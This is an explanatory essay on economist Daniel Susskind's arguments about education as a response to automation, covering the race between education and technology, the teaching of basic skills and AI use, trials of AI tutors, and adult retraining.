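# Daniel Susskind on education as a response to automation, and its limits

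## Why is "more education" the usual answer to automation, and does Susskind accept it?

Daniel Susskind is a British economist who studies how technology affects work. He uses the phrase "more education" for the standard policy answer to automation, which is to give more people more schooling or training so that their skills keep up with machines. He accepts that answer for now, but he thinks schools and universities will have to change what, how and when they teach. He also thinks education could do little about a lasting fall in demand for human labour.

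Susskind came to the subject from government, where he worked in the Prime Minister's Strategy Unit, the Policy Unit at 10 Downing Street and the Cabinet Office, according to *Daniel Susskind*, a short biography from his publisher, Penguin. He is now Mercers' School Memorial Professor of Business at Gresham College, which gives free public lectures in London, and sits on a panel of experts that advises the British government on how AI is changing work. He wrote *The Future of the Professions* (2015) with his father, and *Growth: A Reckoning* (2024) alone. His thinking on education is mostly in two other books and three Gresham lectures. *A World Without Work* (2020) has a chapter on "Education and Its Limits", and *What Should My Children Do?* (September 2026) is a guide for parents. The lectures, also from 2026, return to the subject of the chapter: *Work, Out of Reach* in February, *A World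 Without Work* in April and *Education – And Its Limits* in May.

### The race between education and technology

The economics behind "more education" goes back to Jan Tinbergen, who in 1974 described pay as the outcome of a race between schooling and technology. Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz, two Harvard economists, popularized the idea in their 2008 book *The Race between Education and Technology*, which Susskind puts on his reading lists. New technology raises demand for workers with the skills to use it. Pay gaps hold steady as long as schools and colleges train these workers as fast as demand grows. When they fall behind, employers compete for too few skilled workers, whose wages rise faster than everyone else's.

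Goldin and Katz (2007), in *The Race between Education and Technology*, the paper that preceded the book, set this account against American wages from 1890 to 2005. The spread of high schools from about 1910 did much to narrow the pay gaps between more and less educated workers from 1915 to 1980. After that the supply of college-educated workers grew more slowly, and the college wage premium surged. (The premium is the margin by which graduates out-earn people who stopped at high school.)

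The race fits into one equation. Autor, Goldin and Katz (2020), in *Extending the Race between Education and Technology*, divided the workforce into college-educated workers (s) and high-school-educated workers (u). They assumed that each worker earns what one more such worker would add to output, and derived:

ln(wₛ / wᵤ) = (1/σ) × [D − ln(Lₛ / Lᵤ)]

The left side is the wage gap. D is the demand for graduates relative to other workers, which technology pushes up, and Lₛ / Lᵤ is their relative supply. σ measures how easily employers can substitute one kind of worker for the other. The gap widens whenever D grows faster than the relative supply of graduates. Using data for 1914 to 2017, Autor and colleagues estimate that σ is about 1.62, so a 10 per cent rise in the relative supply of graduates cuts the wage gap by around 6 per cent.

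That supply grew by about 3.1 per cent a year from 1939 to 1979, and the premium shrank a little. From 1979 to 2017 supply grew by only 2.1 per cent a year, and the premium rose from 0.4 to 0.674 on the logarithmic scale. Graduates went from earning about 49 per cent more than high-school workers to earning about 96 per cent more. Autor and colleagues attribute 62 per cent of the turnaround to the slower growth of supply and the rest to faster growth of demand. On their figures, if supply had kept growing at its earlier rate and demand had grown as it did, graduates would have earned only about 57 per cent more in 2017, which gives ministers a reason to want more graduates.

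Schooling was not the only influence on the wage premium, though. The premium fell steeply in the 1940s, probably because of strong unions, tight labour markets and government pressure on wages. The race between education and technology also explains wage inequality less well in this century than in the last. Rising returns to education account for 75 per cent of the growth in American wage inequality between 1980 and 2000, but only 38 per cent between 2000 and 2017, when most of the increase was among graduates. The equation also covers only the relative pay of people who have jobs, and Susskind's verdict depends on whether there are enough jobs.

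### What "more" has meant

Susskind adopts the image of the race and adds that the meaning of "more" in "more education" has changed. At the start of the twentieth century, he says, it meant educating more people. Progress was slow, and he cites Katz and Goldin's observation that even in the 1930s the United States was "virtually alone" in providing free secondary schooling. Other countries caught up, and free secondary schooling is now common.

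By the end of the century, politicians who called for "more education" meant college and university. Susskind gives three examples. In 1996, Bill Clinton introduced tax changes that he hoped would make the 13th and 14th years of education as universal as the first twelve. A few years later, Tony Blair, then British prime minister, said he had "no greater ambition for Britain" than for an ever larger share of its people to go to university. In 2010, Barack Obama warned that a high school diploma would not be enough in the coming decades, and that people would need degrees and workforce training. The two American presidents spoke during the long rise in the premium that Autor and colleagues measured, so their advice fitted the evidence they had.

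The British government still responds to automation with more education, though in a smaller format. It announced a £27 million training scheme alongside its AI and the Future of Work Unit, which Susskind's panel advises. Gresham College's *Professor Daniel Susskind advises Government’s new AI and Future of Work Unit* describes free courses in practical AI skills for all adults, with sessions that can take around 20 minutes and a virtual badge on completion.

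Hillman and Kirchschlaeger (2026), in *AI Lays Bare the Authoritarianism of Modern Work. Time to Rethink Education*, doubt that the bargain still holds. They point out that university attendance in rich countries has reached historic highs while graduates' advantage in the job market has eroded. They put unemployment among Americans aged 22 to 27 at 5.3 per cent. That figure is worrying, but on its own it doesn't show whether young people lack the skills employers want or employers have too few jobs to offer. More schooling might help with a lack of skills but would do very little about a lack of jobs.

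### Two kinds of technological unemployment

Susskind builds his argument on that difference. John Maynard Keynes coined the term "technological unemployment" in an essay he reprinted in 1931. He meant that people were finding ways to save labour faster than they found new uses for it. Economists have not agreed on a definition since, as Küsters and Schneider (2025) show in *What is Technological Unemployment*, a history that starts with Aristotle. Susskind divides technological unemployment into two types.

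In frictional technological unemployment, jobs exist, but displaced workers cannot or will not take them because of their skills, where they live or how they see themselves. Suppose accounting software replaces a bookkeeper while a heating firm in the same town cannot find engineers. A course in heating engineering might get her a job and fill the vacancy. Murnane (2026), in *Guiding Kids to Adapt to a Future With AI*, a review of Susskind's latest book, reports that AI has already reduced the demand for workers in bookkeeping, data entry and customer service and increased it in construction, data science, and heating and cooling.

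In structural technological unemployment, there are too few well-paid jobs for everyone who wants one, however well people are trained. Suppose a hundred qualified heating engineers apply for sixty posts. Taking another course may change who gets them, but forty applicants will still not get one.

Susskind uses "frictional" differently from many labour economics textbooks, which reserve it for short gaps between jobs and call a lasting mismatch of skills "structural". What he calls frictional unemployment can last for years. He says it means little to people in that position whether there are too few jobs or only jobs they cannot do, since they are out of work either way.

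Machines displace people from some tasks and raise the demand for people at others. Susskind calls the second effect the complementing force. He argues that it has been the stronger one so far, which is why earlier generations were wrong to fear a shortage of work. As long as it stays stronger, there will be jobs, and unemployment due to technology will be frictional.

Susskind expects that there will be jobs for now and in the medium term, but that they may "sit out of reach of those workers who want them". A lack of the right skills is one of the main reasons, and education supplies skills. He therefore considers "more education" the best response to the problem he thinks countries have now. Murnane reports losses in some occupations and gains in others, which is roughly what one would expect if Susskind is right about the problem, though a wider decline might also begin this way.

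Education can be the "best" response to automation without being sufficient. By Susskind's own account, it deals only with missing skills. It does not move people to towns with vacancies or make them willing to take work that clashes with their sense of who they are. In February, Susskind called this clash of identity "perhaps the most significant" of the causes of frictional unemployment, which is slightly at odds with putting education first. The two claims are consistent only if skills are the cause that governments can do most about.

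Susskind also attaches the condition that the meaning of "more" must change again, because nobody knows which skills employers will want, and he thinks attempts to identify "future-proof" ones are unlikely to succeed. He calls education an "ineffective" response to structural unemployment and looks to quite different policies for that problem.

### How soon, in 2020 and in 2026

How long education deserves to come first therefore depends on how long the jobs last. In the 2020 book, Susskind expected them to last a fairly long time. He answered "no" to the question of whether there would be enough work for everyone in the twenty-first century, but he expected demand for human work to decline gradually, with some tasks left for people even at the century's end. He found it hard to believe a prediction from a survey of computer scientists, who gave even odds that machines would outperform people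 at every task within 45 years.

In an interview with Andy Fitch about the book, Susskind said that for "the next couple of decades" there would still be lots of work, but more and more people without the skills to do it, so the most important policies would be about education. He was also sceptical that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do nearly all intellectual tasks as well as people or better, would arrive any time soon. His case in 2020 did not depend on AGI, because he thought machines with narrow abilities would be enough, over time, to wear away the demand for labour.

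In 2026 Susskind still expects frictional unemployment to come first and sees structural unemployment as a threat for later in the century, but he now takes the possibility of its early arrival more seriously. In April he discussed the claim, common among the heads of the large technology companies, that within five to ten years they will build an AI that outperforms people at every economically useful task. He argues that this is possible, but does not regard it as inevitable.

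Susskind's essay *What Will Remain for People to Do* supposes that such machines exist and argues that some paid tasks would still be left for people. We would prefer a human being for certain kinds of work, and would think it morally necessary for others. He also uses an argument that economists borrow from trade theory. Even if machines were better at everything, it would be wasteful to leave people idle when machines could concentrate on the tasks where their lead was greatest. None of this, he adds, guarantees a wage that anyone could live on. By Murnane's account, AGI drives the change in the labour market in *What Should My Children Do?*, whereas the argument of the 2020 book did not depend on it.

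Susskind still ranks the two problems in the same order, but the date of the second has become much less certain. He once expected work to be plentiful for a couple of decades from 2020, until about 2040. Technology companies say their machines will outperform people at any job within five to ten years of 2026, or between 2031 and 2036. A child who starts school at five in 2026 turns eighteen in 2039, when Susskind once expected work to still be plentiful, but after the companies' dates. Susskind does not endorse those dates, but he grants that they might be right, in which case "for now" may no longer cover all of that child's schooling.

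## What does Susskind think schools should teach?

Susskind thinks schools should above all teach the basic skills of literacy, numeracy and critical thinking, and how to use AI critically. He arrives at these priorities by rejecting the approach of many governments, careers advisers and parents, who look for "future-proof" skills that they expect to stay valuable because machines will not master them for a long time. Susskind thinks nobody can identify such skills, and his main example is England's decision to teach every child to code.

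### Coding for every child

In 2012 Michael Gove, then education secretary, announced that England would end its old computing lessons, which taught children to use word processors and spreadsheets. Schools began teaching the replacement in September 2014. Children now start to code at five, and from eleven they use at least two programming languages. In a January 2014 speech, *Michael Gove speaks about computing and education technology*, Gove said the new curriculum would "equip every child with the computing skills they need to succeed" in this century.

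Susskind quotes the line correctly but is slightly imprecise about the details. In his May lecture he extends the reform to Wales, and in the new book he dates Gove's hope to 2015, after Gove had moved to another post. He is right that other countries followed. Susskind (2026), in *Wat gaan mijn kinderen later doen?*, the Dutch edition of the book, says that Finland replaced long division with coding in its national curriculum in 2016. In 2019 Joe Biden told a rally that anyone who could throw coal into a furnace could learn to program.

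That same year OpenAI released GPT-2, a language model trained on about eight million web pages to generate text. Nobody had designed it to write code, but some of the pages came from sites where programmers share their work, and it turned out to be fairly good at coding. OpenAI then deliberately trained its next model on billions of lines of code. By January 2026, according to Susskind, Anthropic was reporting that its coding assistant, Claude Code, had written 90 per cent of its own code.

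That figure is sound. Nolan (2026) also reports it in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*, with a spokesperson's estimate of 70 to 90 per cent for Anthropic as a whole. Shares elsewhere were much lower. Microsoft's chief executive put his company's share at about 30 per cent in April 2025, and a study in *Science* found that AI wrote about 29 per cent of American Python functions on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. Both figures are old for this field and have probably risen a good deal.

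Programmers can keep their jobs even when machines write most of the code. In Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that a company where AI writes most of the code usually needs just as many engineers, because they edit the code, write the hardest parts or supervise the AI. Amodei is not a neutral source, and beginners seem to have done worse than he suggests. Stanford researchers Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied American payroll records in 2025 and found that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly a fifth between late 2022 and July 2025, while employment of older developers held steady. Nolan also reports fewer openings for entry-level engineers, but warns that other factors have hurt the job market and that the link to AI is uncertain.

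Susskind says that the English lessons barely prepared children for "the next five years". It is early to say so, because the first children to have had them from the age of five are now 17 or 18, and most have not yet looked for a full-time job.

The lessons also had a purpose besides producing programmers. The Government Technology blog (2015) reports that an education group from five digitally advanced governments, including Britain's, decided that "coding is not enough" and that schools should teach computational thinking, which roughly means breaking a problem into steps that a computer could carry out. Pupils who learned this gained something even if they never wrote code again. Many may not have learned it, since few teachers knew the subject. According to Brookings' *How England implemented its computer science education program* (2021), England trained teachers only modestly for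 the first four years, then had to open a much better-funded centre. It is hard to say that coding was the wrong thing to teach when so many schools could not yet teach it well.

Gove was also less sure of the future than Susskind's account implies. "No one knows precisely what skills children will need in the future," he said in Computing's *After new curriculum guidelines, is education secretary still hedging his bets?*. He did forecast in his 2014 speech that the jobs of the future would demand coding, but he ended the speech by saying that all anyone could do was give children "essential building blocks of knowledge", such as mathematics and computer code. That closing argument is very close to the one Susskind now makes for literacy and numeracy, though they disagree about which skills are the building blocks.

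### Can anyone predict which skills will last?

One failed forecast doesn't show that all such forecasts fail, but Susskind gives other examples. Until recently, leading economists thought that medical diagnosis, driving and identifying birds would be hard to automate, and AI can now do all three. Professionals often told him that a machine would never be creative. On 1 April 2025 the mathematician Timothy Gowers joked online that a chatbot had solved a problem in graph theory he had worked on for a year. In May 2026 he advised mathematicians to sit down before reading that an OpenAI model had solved the planar unit distance problem, one of the best known in geometry. Susskind admits that Gowers was an early user of AI in mathematics, so the contrast is less striking than the two posts make it seem.

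In all these cases people underestimated machines. But Susskind picked them because the forecasts failed, and a fair test would also count forecasts that came true. In the book he writes that future-proof skills do not exist, while in the lecture he makes the weaker claim that it is probably impossible to identify them. His examples support the weaker claim much better. For instance, Petrilli (2026), in *AI, Messy Jobs, and the Future of Schooling*, expects intellectually demanding work that also involves dealing with people to survive automation. Petrilli may well be right, but Susskind argues that a parent can't know this today and shouldn't stake a child's education on it.

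Six years ago Susskind gave advice similar to Petrilli's. In the education chapter of *A World Without Work*, he warned against preparing people for tasks that machines already did well, and suggested work that machines did badly, such as nursing, care and teaching. This advice also relied on a forecast, but not a very long one. A 45-year-old who retrains as a nurse needs it to hold for about twenty years, while a five-year-old would need it to hold for about sixty.

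The two positions are therefore compatible up to a point, but his view seems to have changed. In May 2026 Susskind said he was "increasingly coming to the view" that future-proofing is an illusion. Simon Usborne praises him as "not so foolish as to tell us which jobs will survive" in a *Guardian* review quoted on Penguin Random House's page for the book *What Should My Children Do?* Susskind still sees a future for care, teaching and the arts, but mainly because people may want a human to do them however good machines become.

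Susskind has also grown doubtful about social skills, on which nursing and teaching depend. In the new book he disagrees with Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel Prize-winning economist who thinks AI will make "soft skills" more important. Murnane finds this part of the book less convincing. He grants that AI companions have become good at mimicking empathy, but cites research by Ben Weidmann and David Deming as evidence that communication and teamwork have kept their value as AI has developed.

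In a study published in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT's release, Weidmann and Deming randomly assigned people to a series of small groups. They found that some people consistently made their groups perform better than the members' individual abilities would predict. This is good evidence that social skills matter when people work together, but it can't show whether employers will pay more or less for those skills once AI does part of a team's work.

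Susskind and Murnane may also disagree less than they appear to. Penguin Random House lists "social emotional skills" with literacy and numeracy among the things schools must "double down on", although Susskind left them out when he named the basic skills in his lecture. He seems happy for schools to teach them, as long as nobody promises children that machines will never match people at them.

### Basic skills as a "no-regret strategy"

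Susskind takes seriously the question of why a decline in basic skills should matter. A few hundred years ago, tallow chandlers were highly skilled at making candles by hand, and nobody now regrets the loss of that skill. If machines can read, calculate and reason for us, perhaps we need not regret losing literacy either.

Susskind thinks schools should teach literacy, numeracy and critical thinking because people need them to learn almost anything else. He defends them on the grounds that whatever skills turn out to be valuable will probably depend on them, and doesn't regard them as future-proof, since machines can already do a great deal of reading and arithmetic. His argument still relies on a prediction, but a much safer one than predicting that coding will be valuable.

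Susskind calls teaching the basics a "no-regret strategy", a term he takes from game theory. Regret has a simple definition there. Suppose a school chooses to teach a, and the future turns out to be s. The school's regret is the difference between the best result it could have had in that future and the result it got:

R(a, s) = max_b U(b, s) − U(a, s)

U(b, s) is the value of teaching b if s happens, and the maximum is over everything the school could have taught. A choice involves no regret if R is zero in every possible future. Basic skills can't strictly meet that standard, because time spent on fractions could have gone to music or French, and in some futures a pupil would have gained more from the French. Susskind needs only the weaker claim that teaching the basics will lead to little regret in any future he can imagine, while a school that concentrates on one advanced skill risks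 a lot. That seems right, though it doesn't settle how many hours the basics should get.

Susskind worries that children are already losing these skills. He cites PISA, a set of tests that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, gives to 15-year-olds around the world every few years. He says that scores changed little between 2000 and 2009 and then began to fall. Critics of social media blame features such as "like" buttons and infinite scrolling, which spread at about that time. Susskind fears that AI will worsen the decline because handing a problem to a chatbot is so easy.

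When Susskind gave the lecture, the latest OECD test results were from 2022. The 2025 results, published in September 2026, were worse. The National (2026) gives the OECD averages as 465 in maths, 463 in reading and 484 in science, against an original baseline of 500 in each. The OECD found "huge drops in reading" and says "hasty reading", which is quick but inaccurate, nearly doubled to 9 per cent between 2018 and 2025. It also found that 46 per cent of students use AI chatbots at least once a week to help them learn.

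PISA can't establish a link between the last two figures, because it tests a different group of 15-year-olds each time and can't separate the effect of AI from everything else that happened to them. The decline was under way years before ChatGPT, so AI did not start it. The students who took the 2025 tests were about ten when the pandemic closed their schools. Social media fits the timing better, but it doesn't obviously explain why some countries did so much worse than others. In the OECD's *The State of Global Education, according to PISA*, maths scores fall by 22 points in member countries between 2015 and 2025 but by only 8 elsewhere, where many teenagers also have smartphones. Adults have also become worse at basic skills, according to Susskind, so schools are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

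The 2025 tests also bear on his claim that other skills rest on the basic ones. OECD (2026) figures show that almost two-thirds of students in member countries reached the expected level in computational problem solving, but only half of all students reached both that level and basic proficiency in reading, maths and science. Most of the good problem-solvers therefore had the basics, as Susskind would expect. But roughly one student in seven reached the problem-solving level without at least one of the basics, so the dependence is looser than the word "foundation" suggests.

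### A third of teaching time for AI

Susskind predicts that the future will be full of machines far more capable than today's, which few people would dispute. His second proposal is therefore to spend a third of teaching time, from primary school to professional training, on how to use them. For a pupil with 25 hours of lessons a week, that is more than eight hours.

The fraction comes from Susskind's experience teaching economics at Oxford, where his first-year students spent a third of their time on mathematical methods that they would need in every other part of the subject. This is a weak basis for redesigning primary school, because the mathematics in a first-year economics course hardly changes from one decade to the next, while AI products change every few months. In the lecture, Susskind offers the figure mainly to give "a sense of the ambition", which is probably the best way to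 take it.

Gove scrapped the old computing lessons because they taught children to use programs that were nearly obsolete. He thought this was about as useful as teaching them to send a telex. Lessons on using a 2026 chatbot well could become outdated just as quickly.

Susskind's emphasis on *critical* use is a partial answer, because he also wants pupils to learn when not to believe a machine, and that habit of checking should outlast any particular product. He cites Damien Charlotin, a researcher who has collected almost 1,500 legal cases involving material made up by AI. He also quotes the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who called today's AI systems "idiots savants", and wants children to be able to tell which half of the description applies.

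However, a lawyer is more likely to notice an invented case if she knows the real ones, which is a problem for the proposal. Christodoulou (2025), in *Education isn't working*, argues that using AI in the classroom leaves students less able to do jobs that use AI. Daisy Christodoulou works for No More Marking, which itself uses AI to assess schoolwork, and she supports using AI in the workplace. But the aim at work is to finish a task efficiently, while the aim at school is to learn. People will pay a lawyer who can skim a chatbot's answer and make two vital corrections, a skill that takes years to learn, but they won't pay much for someone who only types in questions.

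Christodoulou draws on research into how people acquire complex skills, which they do by practising smaller parts that often look nothing like the finished job. A trainee plumber doesn't learn much by glancing at some pipes and pointing at a washer, even if that is all an expert seems to do. Her argument is strong against letting pupils use AI to write their essays, but weaker against having them look for mistakes in an AI's essay, provided they know enough about the subject to find them.

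### "Teach both, test both"

Susskind told his audience that the "big question" was how to teach people to use AI without undermining their basic skills, and referred them to the book for an answer. The book's answer, which comes from the history of the pocket calculator, is to "teach both, test both".

*New Technology To Render Long Division Dead as a Dodo Bird* (Education Week, January 1982) reported that Richard Anderson, president of the Mathematical Association of America, predicted that calculators and computers would end long division on paper. The same year, a committee of inquiry under Wilfred Cockcroft reported to the British government on school mathematics. The committee wanted children to learn to use calculators, but thought they would still need mental arithmetic. English schools still roughly follow that principle. Children learn long division at primary school, and at 16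 they sit three maths papers, two with a calculator and one without.

Applied to AI, the rule would have pupils learn to write essays both with and without a chatbot, and take an exam in each. The exam without a chatbot would give them a reason to keep practising, and examiners could set harder questions in the exam that allows one. This partly answers Christodoulou's objection, because pupils would still get the practice she thinks they need.

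The comparison between AI and calculators has its limits. The Irish Times' *What Should My Children Do? by Daniel Susskind* (2026) observes that Susskind "leans heavily" on it. His publisher calls AI "the 21st century's calculator", but Susskind told his Gresham audience that we cannot treat AI like a calculator, because we can trust a calculator's answer. Jackson (2025) rejects the comparison in the title of *LLMs are not calculators*.

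Apart from reliability, chatbots differ from calculators in how much of a pupil's work they can do. A pupil with a calculator still has to read the question and decide what to work out, but a chatbot can do both and write the answer too. Those are the skills Susskind wants to protect, so pupils would probably need far more unaided practice than calculators made necessary. If that practice has to come first, as Christodoulou's argument implies, a third of the timetable is too much AI for a primary school, whatever the right share is at university.

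## How, and at what ages, does he think people should learn?

Susskind wants schools to teach pupils to use AI, and he also wants AI to do some of the teaching. The way schools teach "has not really changed for centuries", according to the summary of his May lecture. He would like AI to tutor pupils individually, and trainees to practise in simulated workplaces. He also wants governments to pay for people to learn throughout their working lives, rather than mainly in childhood.

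### Bloom's two sigmas

Susskind bases his case for personal tuition on a 1984 paper by the American psychologist Benjamin Bloom. Bloom reported that the average pupil with a personal tutor outperformed about 98 per cent of pupils in an ordinary class. He called this the "2 sigma problem". The problem was the cost of giving every child a tutor, and sigma stands for a standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average.

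The figure of 98 per cent assumes that scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Half the pupils in an ordinary class then score below the average. Another 34 per cent score up to one standard deviation above it, and another 14 per cent between one and two. A pupil two standard deviations above the average has therefore overtaken nearly 98 per cent of the class. The same reasoning turns any gain into a percentile:

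percentile = 100 × Φ(d)

Here d is the gain in standard deviations, and Φ(d) is the share of the bell curve that lies below d.

Nobody has repeated Bloom's result. Paul von Hippel (2024), in Education Next's *Two-Sigma Tutoring*, points out that tutoring was only part of what Bloom's tutored pupils received. According to No More Marking's *Bloom's famous 2 sigma tutoring paper is incredibly misleading*, Bloom was reporting data from experiments run by two doctoral students. His famous graph of pupils moving from the 50th percentile to the 98th is a stylised drawing.

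Later research finds much smaller effects. A 2020 review of 96 tutoring studies, summarised by the learning-technology company Growth Engineering, found an average gain of 0.37 standard deviations. On a normal distribution, that would take an average pupil to about the 64th percentile. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, cite a 2024 review that puts the gain at 0.29, or about the 61st percentile. Both are good results for education research, where the median effect across 747 randomised trials was 0.10. Susskind is right that tutoring works, but the figure he gave his audience is more than five times what these reviews found.

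### Trials of AI tutors

An AI tutor with a fraction of Bloom's effect could still be worth having, because it costs much less than a human tutor. Susskind's evidence that AI can tutor well is mainly personal. He praises Khanmigo, a chatbot that the online school Khan Academy built with OpenAI to help pupils with its exercises. A fellow economist told him that GPT had solved the Ramsey growth model, which takes a good first-year graduate student a few hours, and had explained every step. Susskind remembered waiting a week to ask his own tutor about the same problem. He considers the latest systems better at explaining and questioning than many of the teachers he has watched, himself included.

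Good explanations help only the pupils who ask for them, and many would rather have the answer. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran a trial with nearly a thousand pupils. It consisted of four 90-minute maths sessions at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some pupils practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints instead of answers, and the rest without AI. The ordinary chatbot raised practice grades by 48 per cent, and the hinting version by 127 per cent.

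When the researchers took the AI away, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than pupils who had never had one. Those who had used the hinting version scored about the same as pupils without AI, so the safeguards prevented the harm without improving scores. Knowledge at Wharton reports that pupils who used AI were too optimistic about their learning. Newer models make fewer mistakes than GPT-4 did, but pupils can still copy their answers.

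Ordinary chatbots can also help. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. A randomly chosen group, who were allowed to use AI, scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on a test immediately afterwards and 0.21 higher a week later, though the later gain fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Most of the students who used AI asked it to explain things. A few had it write the essay for them. They handed in much better essays, but a week later, working alone, they wrote no better than students who had not been given AI.

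The time limit may explain much of the difference between the two trials. Unlike teenagers doing homework, the undergraduates had little to gain by finishing early. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of Chinese secondary pupils in which AI lowered exam scores mostly among those who finished their homework fastest. Pupils who used AI but spent as long on their homework as everyone else scored as well as pupils without it.

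AI has done better in schools when an adult stayed in charge. Google's LearnLM team and Eedi tested it on 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British schools (*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, 2025). When a pupil got a maths question wrong, Eedi's website offered either a written hint or an online chat with a tutor. The tutor was either a person or a Google model, with a person checking each of the model's messages. Pupils got the first question on the next topic right 66.2 per cent of the time after a chat with the AI, 60.7 per cent after a chat with a person and 56.2 per cent after a hint. Chance could account for the gap between the AI and the human tutors, but the AI probably did at least as well. The people checking the AI's messages changed about a quarter of them, most often because it kept asking questions after a pupil had lost patience.

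*Teaching with Gemini* (Google's LearnLM team and Fab AI, 2026) reports a larger trial in Sierra Leone, with 1,763 pupils in 48 classes. In half of the classes, teachers used Google's Gemini in every other maths lesson for eight weeks, and pupils worked with it in pairs. Those classes gained 0.26 standard deviations over the others, enough to take an average pupil to the 60th percentile. But the gains were very uneven. On the trial's estimates, a pupil who began one standard deviation above the average gained about 0.45, while one who began equally far below it gained only about 0.06. Susskind hopes that AI will adapt to each pupil's strengths and weaknesses, but here it seems to have widened the gap between pupils. Google made the AI in both trials and helped to run them, so it would be good for someone else to repeat them.

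Across 14 other trials, Contractor and Reyes find an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations on unaided tests, enough to move an average student to about the 58th percentile. That is somewhat less than human tutors achieve. *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a continually updated review of generative AI in maths teaching, estimates a gain of 0.68 when AI supplements normal lessons and 0.09 when it replaces the teacher. Some of the studies it covers were not randomised, and 0.68 looks high next to the trials above. This evidence weighs against employing fewer teachers. Susskind doesn't propose that, but a finance minister might take the idea from his remark that AI teaches better than many teachers.

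### Practising on a simulated case

Susskind also proposes teaching through simulation, as engineers do. Nuclear plant managers learn to keep a reactor stable by working on a virtual one, and astronauts practise spacewalks without leaving Earth. He exaggerates when he says that outside engineering "we don't really do it", since doctors practise on mannequins and law students argue invented cases in mock courts. But these exercises take up a lot of staff time, and AI might reduce that time enough to make weekly sessions practical.

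His example is a junior lawyer, who typically spends the first five to ten years of her career finding, assembling and reviewing documents. In a simulation, she could run a major dispute from the start, with AI producing the documents, playing the client, arguing the other side and acting as judge. She would practise work that most lawyers reach late in their careers, if at all. Simulations might also become necessary if firms give the document work to AI and juniors can no longer learn by doing it.

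Susskind cites no trial of this in law. There is some evidence from outside engineering, medicine and aviation, mostly from universities. In 2020 Olga Chernikova and colleagues pooled 145 studies of simulations in higher education and found an average gain of 0.85 standard deviations in complex skills. Many of the studies came from medicine, but some involved trainee teachers. This is only weak evidence that beating an AI opponent helps a lawyer persuade a real judge.

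A reactor simulator works because engineers know the physics and can check the simulator against a real reactor. No equations describe how a judge decides, and language models still invent cases, so a trainee might learn to win in simulation with arguments that would fail in court. Contractor and Reyes also cite a 2026 study in which senior patent lawyers did better unaided work after using an AI drafting assistant, but junior ones did not. A drafting assistant is not a simulation, but beginners may well need an experienced colleague to tell them what the AI got wrong.

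### Spending on adults

If nobody knows which skills employers will want, people will need to be able to change direction later in life. Susskind thinks they should retrain "with the same intensity and seriousness" as they were first educated, but he thinks public spending makes this almost impossible. He says the US spends about $18,000 a year on each public school child from the age of five to 18, and an average of about $10 a year on each adult.

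The school figure is about right. Federal statistics put total spending at roughly $18,600 a pupil in 2020–21, including buildings and interest on debt. The adult figure is harder to check, because it depends on what counts as education. *Navigating Public Job Training* (Deming, Gable and colleagues, 2023), the Harvard report that Susskind recommends, describes the main federal programme. In 2019 Congress gave it about $2.1 billion for adults and workers who had lost their jobs, or a little over $8 for every American adult. Most of that paid for careers advice and help with finding work. Training cost $427 million, less than $2 an adult. But these sums leave out the federal grants and loans available to adults who go to college.

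Averaging over all adults also obscures how few get any training. The programme trained about 220,000 people a year, fewer than one adult in a thousand, at an average cost of $1,854 each.

Susskind calls Singapore's SkillsFuture scheme "comfortably the most ambitious", but says that even there people over 40 get only a one-off credit worth about $3,000. That credit, of S$4,000, dates from 2024. He leaves out most of what Singapore offers this group. The government also subsidises course fees heavily, and in 2025 it began paying an allowance to people aged 40 and over on certain full-time courses. The allowance replaces half of their previous income, up to S$3,000 a month, for up to two years, so the maximum is S$72,000, or more than US$50,000. Singapore is therefore much closer to what Susskind wants than readers would think from his figure.

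England has chosen to offer loans through its Lifelong Learning Entitlement, which will let people up to the age of 60 borrow the equivalent of four years' university fees and spend it on single modules as well as whole degrees. In 2025 the government said the first courses would start in January 2027. The scheme should suit people who want to study a little at a time, but a 50-year-old who has just lost her job may not want to go into debt for a course that might not lead to a new job.

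### Does retraining work?

Spending more on adult education makes sense only if adults get enough out of it, and the evidence on that is mixed. Low spending is not in itself a reason to spend more, because children have decades to use what they learn and, by Susskind's own account, later skills build on early ones.

Susskind admits that adult education is "a complete mess". Deming and colleagues studied the training vouchers that unemployed and low-paid people in the United States can get. Holders choose from about 75,000 courses. For more than three-quarters of these, the official website had no data on how many trainees finished, how many found work or what they earned. Over 40 per cent of trainees earned less than $25,000 a year, and about 10,000 courses prepared people for occupations that government forecasters expect to shrink. Rachel Lipson, one of Deming's co-authors, said in Open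 Campus' *A call to move beyond vouchers for workforce training* (2023) that she was "baffled by why we do this voucher thing". She and her colleagues want both more money and reform, but without reform the money would mostly buy more of the same courses.

The most common courses train medical assistants, who earn under $24,000 a year. According to Murnane, Susskind expects care work and nursing to become more valuable if AGI arrives. But people who retrain now have to live on those jobs' current wages.

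Training works much better when it prepares people for jobs in a particular industry and the provider works closely with employers. Deming and colleagues name Year Up, Per Scholas and Project QUEST as American programmes with a record of raising earnings. Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed randomised trials of programmes like these in 2022 and found that earnings rose by between just over a tenth and more than a third. They cost between $8,000 and $35,000 a person, partly because they give trainees a lot of personal support. They also screen applicants, so they might not work as well for everyone who loses a job.

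Only some of the workers whose jobs are exposed to AI would need such a programme. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* estimates that, of the 34.7 million workers in the most exposed quarter of the workforce, 23.9 million are better placed than most to change jobs. It counts 3.3 million workers as highly exposed and badly placed to move. Training all 3.3 million at the prices above would cost between $26 billion and $116 billion. The lower figure is about what the United States spends each year on Pell grants, its main grants for undergraduates. The country could afford this, but nobody has tried these programmes on anything like that scale.

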